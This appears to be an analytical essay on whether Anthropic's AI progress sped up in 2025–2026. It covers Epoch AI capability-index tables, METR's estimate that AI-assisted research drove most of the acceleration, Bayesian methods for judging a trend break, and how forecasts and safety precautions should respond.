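Anthropic was behind the leading companies for most of 2025. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Mythos jump might simply be Anthropic catching up. The next table uses Epoch AI's September data to compare the industry's line with each public Claude model from February 2025 to June 2026 that beat all earlier ones.

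| Model | Release date | ECI | Line on that date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 143.7 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 | −4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 | 150.0 | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | 152.1 | −5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
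| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic's score rose 12.5 points in 197 days, or about 23 points a year. The trend line rose 7.7 points in the same period, keeping its usual slope. The extra gain moved Anthropic from well below the line to slightly above it.

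The industry's slope could stay the same because a company that sets no records doesn't affect it. Ten of the thirteen models in Epoch's fit came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one, Fable 5, from Anthropic. A company that starts 4.3 points below the industry's line and gains nine points a year on it needs almost six months to catch up, and until then even a large acceleration doesn't show in the industry's trend.

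Two end points are weak evidence for a rate of 23 points a year. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Epoch's intervals for them give a range of roughly 16 to 31 points a year. The result also depends heavily on Fable 5. Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, was almost four points below the line, and the rate from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 was only 15 points a year. Most of the catching up in the public data therefore came in a single step, when Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available.

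The table also supports METR's caveat that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, the company gained fewer than nine points a year and fell further behind. Including those seven months in the baseline makes the later speed-up look larger. Anthropic averaged 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Sonnet 4.5, and 22.4 from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, a ratio of 1.7. Compared with the first of those years alone, when Anthropic gained 15.5 points, the ratio is only about 1.5. These ratios use public ECI points, so they are a rough check on METR's figure and can't correct it.

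Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, but that doesn't explain how it improved faster than they did. A company that is behind can copy known methods or hire people who know them, which would help it reach the frontier but not pass it. Once it reached the frontier, its pace should fall to that of its competitors. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In Epoch's November edition, Anthropic gained 22 points in the 350 days from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2, again about 23 points a year.

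That edition also puts Opus 4.5 only one point behind Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, so Anthropic had less ground to make up on the industry. From Gemini 3 Pro to Astra, the best score rose by 16 points in just over nine months, or 20 points a year. On the revised scale, Anthropic's competitors may have sped up as well, though this rate is again based on only two end points.

### A delayed effect of reasoning models

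The most detailed rival explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), in a comment added to the 2024 thread after METR's assessment. The comment attributes the public frontier's acceleration in 2024 largely to OpenAI, which then set most of the records. Anthropic's trend did not bend until late 2025, and that bend is visible in the ordinary ECI without any unreleased models.

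On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so nostalgebraist asks why the later break needs a new cause. Anthropic could have started using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

This fits the steady industry trend well, since the frontier didn't speed up twice, but the timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points more than the best Claude model of four months earlier. If reasoning were enough to start a faster trend, the scores of the next models should have kept rising quickly, but Anthropic gained only 2.6 points from February to early August.

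The explanation could still be right if Anthropic trained its first reasoning models on a small scale and expanded that training only in late 2025. METR was in a good position to check, because it saw internal data on reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area of training. It says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in the late-2025 acceleration. So nostalgebraist may be right about how the faster trend began, even if METR is right about what sustained it a year later.

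### From a steeper line to its cause

The AECI scores are evidence that the slope changed, but they don't show why. METR's claim that AI caused most of the change depends on other evidence.

METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. The published argument does not include the figures behind this claim, but the claim is plausible. Under the logarithmic formula of Ho and colleagues, compute would have to grow almost 150-fold a year to double the slope on its own.

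A large one-off increase in compute is harder to rule out. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. By the same formula, a fivefold increase in compute on top of normal growth would add about 6.4 ECI points, similar to the 5.8 AECI points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's old trend. The two scales differ, and a model's size is only a rough guide to its training compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview's compute may instead have been on trend, and that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less than the trend predicts.

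METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. Rodriguez outlines the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted. Anthropic's use of AI kept growing over the same period, and so did its estimated share of the acceleration.

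This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher favoured a cause that Anthropic redacted, though it is clear from the text that it was not AI. These are individual opinions, but they show that insiders disagree about the cause.

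The direct evidence on productivity supports METR's view but is hard to convert into a rate of progress. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

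Even an accurate estimate of 12 would not mean that the models improve 12 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and some work can't be done in parallel. A simple formula shows how large the difference can be:

pace of progress = (staff productivity)^a

Here both quantities equal 1 without AI, and a determines how much extra staff output raises the pace. For a productivity of 12 to double the pace, a must be 0.28. A productivity of 6 would then multiply the pace by 1.65, and a productivity of 4 by 1.47. The last result agrees with Anthropic's April calculation that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace. But a was chosen to fit the first figure, so the agreement shows only that the polls and METR's estimate are compatible.

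Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) based his estimate on merged code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. His estimate is for an individual researcher, so the effect on the company's progress would be smaller.

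### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions and describe what was missing. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80% estimate.

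Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He thought publishing the exact causes would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

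That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the company under review still decided what the public could see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism of METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation and contrasts this with the independence expected of bank examiners. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for its work, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

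METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement, because its tests cover only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Naam makes a stronger version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter research tasks than benchmark trends predict. From June to October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than those trends implied.

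Naam's evidence hardly covers Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind. The evidence is also consistent with a doubling of AECI growth, because scores can rise faster while practical usefulness lags behind. But it makes reading METR's result as a doubling in the value of Anthropic's models risky.

Tests of public models allow a partial check. On 20 November, METR followed its assessment with evaluations of public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Such tests can help show whether models are improving faster, but not how much of Anthropic's progress depends on using the models.

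### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public position in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The September estimate of at least 1.5 also did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling. Six weeks later, METR reported a doubling. Anthropic's and METR's positions are closer than they seem because they concern different quantities.

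METR's factor of 2 covers acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it adds 0.8 to an earlier pace of 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.24 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.6 for its high figure of 3. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI alone had not yet doubled the pace, but only by a small margin.

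The baseline and the dates differ as well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the doubling. METR's figure uses the average from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which is easier to double than the fastest rate within that period. The figure also includes models that Anthropic finished after its August report.

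There is still disagreement about how to present a result so close to two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, with a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

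By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to that view, saying in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

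## What a break should change in a forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, much earlier than they did before. The term means an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group published the new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and METR's finding was the largest single reason for the change.

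Their evidence came from inside one company. An analyst who has only the public index faces the more modest question of how much to change next year's forecast when a new model scores above the line.

### Four ways to continue from 167

For convenience, the table starts from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 on 3 September 2026. That is 1.7 points above Epoch's line, which rises 14.2 points a year. The table's four continuations from that score are illustrations, not predictions.

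| Continuation | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Reaches 180 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the line | 168.8 | 172.4 | 179.5 | September 2027 |
| Level shift, old slope | 170.6 | 174.1 | 181.2 | August 2027 |
| Slope doubles | 174.1 | 181.2 | 195.4 | February 2027 |
| Slope halves | 168.8 | 170.6 | 174.1 | July 2028 |

The forecast depends mainly on whether the slope has changed. The return to the line and the level shift stay 1.7 points apart, or about six weeks of progress, however far ahead the forecast goes, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A doubled slope ends the year 14 points above the level shift, and a halved slope ends it seven points below.

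Three months of scores aren't enough to distinguish between a slowdown, a return to the line and a doubled slope. The slowdown and the return to the line both give 168.8, because a model that starts above the line takes a while to fall below it. The doubled slope gives 174.1, which is inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for early December, 165.2 to 175.0. It doesn't reach the upper end of the interval until around 1 January 2027.

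### From points to hours

A score of 195 means little by itself. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement of the index pointed out that the index had no human baseline and no score that stood for human-level AI. Forecasters therefore convert points into a more familiar measure, usually METR's time horizon.

Under Epoch AI's launch-time rule that every 5 points double the horizon, a gain of 14 points in a year multiplies the horizon by about 7, and a gain of 28 points multiplies it by 2^(28/5), or about 49. At half the usual slope, a year's gain is 7 points, which multiplies the horizon by about 2.6.

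Small errors in the rule grow quickly. Ho and colleagues' formula implies 4.5 points per doubling, which changes the factors for 14 and 28 points to 8.6 and 75. With 6 points per doubling, they fall to 5 and 25.

The rule also comes from a time when the best models scored about 150 and had horizons of a few hours. A score of 195 is nine doublings above GPT-5, which would turn its three-hour horizon into one of about 1,500 hours. The longest task in METR's benchmark takes 30 hours, as Todd notes, so nobody could measure such a horizon with the current tasks.

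The relation may bend before then. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster and faster, because a model that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should also manage several months. In that case, each doubling of the horizon would take fewer ECI points than before. A commenter under his post disagrees, arguing that junior programmers who handle two-week tasks well don't automatically become good at running a large project for years. If that is right, the longest tasks may need abilities that the index hardly measures.

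### How far one score should move the odds

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise a probability after a surprising score. For illustration, suppose a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that the slope had doubled three months before a new model came out. On average, the model would score 3.5 points above the old line if the slope had doubled, and on the line if it hadn't changed.

Suppose also that scores scatter around either value with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. This is the width of Epoch's interval for 3 September expressed as a standard deviation, so it includes uncertainty about the line itself. For a model r points above the line, the likelihood ratio is

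ratio = exp(3.5 × (r − 1.75) / 2.7²)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the score is if the slope has doubled than if it has stayed the same. Multiplying the prior odds of a doubling, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives the new odds.

| Distance above the line | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the slope doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.43 | 5% |
| 1.7 points | 0.98 | 10% |
| 3.5 points | 2.3 | 20% |
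| 5.5 points | 6.0 | 40% |

Astra's score, 1.7 points above the line, doesn't change the probability that the slope has changed, because it is almost exactly halfway between what the two slopes predict. A model 5.5 points above the line, at the edge of Epoch's interval, would raise that probability to 40%, so the old slope would still be more likely.

The probability depends heavily on the inputs. With a prior of 2%, the same 5.5 points give only 11%, and with a prior of 25% they give 67%. Using only the scatter of past models around the fitted line, 1.2 points, would give more than 99%, which is far too confident because it treats the line and the scores as exactly known.

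The calculation so far leaves out the level shift. Suppose the forecaster also gives a one-off jump of 3.5 points a 10% chance, which leaves 80% for no change. The jump and the doubled slope predict the same score for this first model, so a high score raises the probability of both equally. After a model scores 5.5 points above the line, the jump and the doubled slope each have a probability of 30%, and no change has 40%. The doubled slope therefore gains less than it did when the jump was left out. If the forecaster had started with 20% for the jump and 70% for no change, the doubled slope would rise to only 24%.

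A forecaster who averages the three paths would now predict about 186 for the following September, up from 182 before the surprising model. But the unchanged slope gives 179.5, the jump 183 and the doubled slope 197, so none of the paths leads to 186. Reporting the three scores with their probabilities is more informative than reporting the average.

The next model's score makes it much easier to tell the explanations apart. The table assumes the model comes out three months later and that the error in its score is independent of the error in the previous model's score.

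| Next model's distance above the old line | No change | One-off jump | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 3.5 points | 29% | 50% | 22% |
| 7 points | 3% | 29% | 68% |

Claude Fable 5.2 provides an example with real scores. Its five-point lead over Astra puts it at about 172 on the older scale, or 4.1 points above the line. With the same priors, the two models' scores together raise the probability of a doubled slope from 10% to about 17%, and the probability of a jump to about 23%. Epoch scored both models with many of the same tests, so their errors are probably not independent and the update should be smaller. A forecaster who also believes METR's estimate for Anthropic has reason to start from a higher prior, though that estimate covers only one company and the index tracks the industry.

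### How trend forecasts have fared

The hindsight forecast that Ho and colleagues made from September 2024 was slightly too low, which they attribute to the arrival of reasoning models. The size of the error depends on where the trend line starts, so two analysts forecasting on the same day could miss by very different amounts. A straight line through the five records from GPT-4 to September 2024, rising 2.3 points a year, would have predicted 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

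In October 2025, Ho and colleagues also forecast capability three years ahead. They added 0.55 units a year and projected about 4.4 in October 2028, or roughly 192 ECI points. Their trend reaches 164 in September 2026, the month Astra scored 167. The forecast has been a little low so far, but the comparison mixes editions of the index, and a three-point gap could be noise.

Their translation into a time horizon is much less certain. They give 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into their published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 40-hour working weeks. A reader needs to know which kind of week each forecaster means before comparing two such figures.

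People who forecast events instead of scores have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its detailed 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They take METR's estimate to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that at less than 4%.

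Some of the revisions in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) came more from judgement than from a trend. The update moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using the AI. New results from three models supported faster growth in the time horizon, but Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A single model can therefore change a forecast both through its score and through the forecaster's view of what the score means.

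### What forecasters do with the index now

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive to an older one based on the time horizon. The new ones use the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

For revenue, the AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve to past data and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. As a formula,

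growth in revenue = 10^(gain in ECI / 15)

Each additional point corresponds to about 17% more revenue. A year at the usual slope would multiply revenue by almost 9, and a year at twice that slope by nearly 80. The level shift of 1.7 points adds only 30%, again far less than a change of slope.

The forecasters don't fully trust the curve relating ECI to revenue, because the relation may not stay exponential and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. They therefore assume that revenue is currently growing five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's had grown ten times a year.

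OpenAI's figures give a further reason for caution. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Its best ECI score rose by about 12 points in that time. The formula predicts a sixfold increase in revenue for a rise of that size, but revenue only tripled. Part of the link between the index and revenue probably comes from Anthropic's growing market share.

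The method based on programmers' speed-up shows most directly how a model above the line can distort a forecast. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The speed-up minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual ECI trend. Kokotajlo's own median is 5 months.

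He puts the present speed-up at 2 and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. Subtracting 1, which represents no speed-up, leaves a gain that must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, so the doubling time determines the arrival date.

| Doubling time | Time needed from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, surveys taken at face value | 8 months | April 2027 |
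| 3.5 months, corrected for the ECI trend | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months, Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |

The forecast date moves by seven months depending on whether the forecaster treats one model's lead as a lasting change or a one-off. The surveys only weakly support a date that precise.

Todd used other data to check an apparent acceleration instead of extending it. In the spring of 2026 he asked whether the Mythos Preview jump also appeared in four other places:

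- **Time horizon:** Opus 4.6 was still on trend, and METR had not yet measured Mythos Preview. Todd proposed its 80% horizon as a test, with about six hours as the sign of a real jump.
- **Revenue:** The combined revenue of the main companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's own growth had stayed at three to four times a year, and the total sped up mainly because Anthropic made up more of it.
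- **Researchers' productivity:** He preferred an outside estimate of a 1.6-fold gain, which would raise the pace of progress only about 1.2-fold.
- **The price of computing power:** It had risen 30% in four months after falling about 30% a year, as one would expect if better AI made chips more valuable.

Todd concluded that an acceleration was possible but that catching up or an unusually large training run explained the jump better. He also asked whether the next one or two big models would be above trend on the ECI, Epoch's public index. Fable 5 and Astra both landed close to the trend line, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing faster than OpenAI's. Both results fit an acceleration at one company that had not yet changed the industry's trend.

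### One line or several

The straight line has two numbers to estimate, and it has worked well over short periods, as with Astra. Sticking to it also avoids the worst mistakes that come from changing a forecast to fit a single model.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* illustrates the danger. It estimates Mythos Preview's score at about 161. Anthropic's two possible slopes, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, would raise that to 190 or 228 a year later. The article also calculates that if the time horizon doubled every month, it would exceed five working years by the end of 2026. Its author considers this unlikely and treats Mythos Preview as an outlier.

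One reason to mix several curves in a forecast is that past data rule out few of them. In Epoch AI's comparison, which looked no further than 12 months ahead, several rising curves did nearly as well as the best one. A forecaster who uses only the straight line gives the others no weight, which the data don't justify. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, which is a known mechanism for acceleration.

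Suppose the forecast for September 2027 is 179.5 with a scatter of 2.7 points. The chance of a score above 185 is then about 2%. If the forecaster adds a 10% chance that the slope has doubled, the median hardly moves, but the chance of a score above 185 rises to 12%. Including that possibility therefore matters much more to someone who has to prepare for fast progress than to someone who wants the most likely score.

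The weights are still a matter of judgement, and a mixture can still be too narrow. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues discarded all the simulated futures in their model that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining ones gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extending the recent pace gave July or September. But the model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the remaining futures came from its extremes. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong, and the forecasters looked for errors without reaching a firm conclusion.

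In the thezvi blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that forecasters were too sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. In his view, the companies' own statements should have persuaded them months earlier. That is an argument for giving acceleration reasonable weight from the start, so that no single report has to move a forecast by years. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%.

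### How long to wait

A forecaster who keeps the simple line needs a rule for giving it up. Suppose the forecaster accepts a doubled slope once its probability passes 90%, using the same illustrative priors and assuming one record-setting model every three months. If the slope has doubled and each model scores exactly as expected, the probability is 18% after the first model, 64% after the second and 98% after the third. The forecaster would therefore accept the change after three models, which takes nine months.

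More frequent releases don't shorten the wait much. With seven records a year, each model has had less time to move away from the old line, so the forecaster needs five of them, which takes more than eight months. If successive models share some of their measurement error, the wait is longer at either release rate.

With a mixture, every new model changes the weights, so the forecast moves a little after the first high score and further after the next, with no single moment of acceptance. The forecast also moves more in response to noise, which may be inconvenient for anyone who needs a single figure for planning, but it doesn't stay unchanged for nine months.

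If the slope doubles, then in the nine months before the simple-line forecaster accepts the change, developers will make as much progress as they would have made in 18 months at the old rate. The index will then be more than 10 points above the old line, and any safeguards planned for that level under a safety policy will be nine months late.

The right moment to act depends on what each mistake costs. Acting is worthwhile when

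probability of acceleration > N / (N + F)

where N is the cost of precautions that turn out to be needless and F is the cost of failing to take them when they were needed. If failure is four times as costly, the threshold is 20%. In the example with three explanations, one model 5.5 points above the line is enough to pass it, while a model like Astra is not. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50% and the policy has to wait for a second high score.

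Anthropic's threshold also covers an expected doubling of the pace, so it doesn't require proof from later models. But people who accept the same productivity figures can still disagree about whether the company has reached it. Forecasting AI Futures reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt converts a fourfold gain in staff productivity into progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than that fourfold gain.

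Precautions also differ in how easily a company can undo them. A company loses little by adding tests or tightening access to a new model if the alarm proves false, so a single high score can justify either step. Ho and colleagues' detection method could be used to trigger these steps because it reacts quickly, despite its frequent false alarms. A company loses far more from a long pause in training, so a pause needs either stronger evidence or a much larger danger to justify it. Zvi adds that any such plan has to work if superhuman AI research arrives in 2027 and must not collapse if that takes longer.
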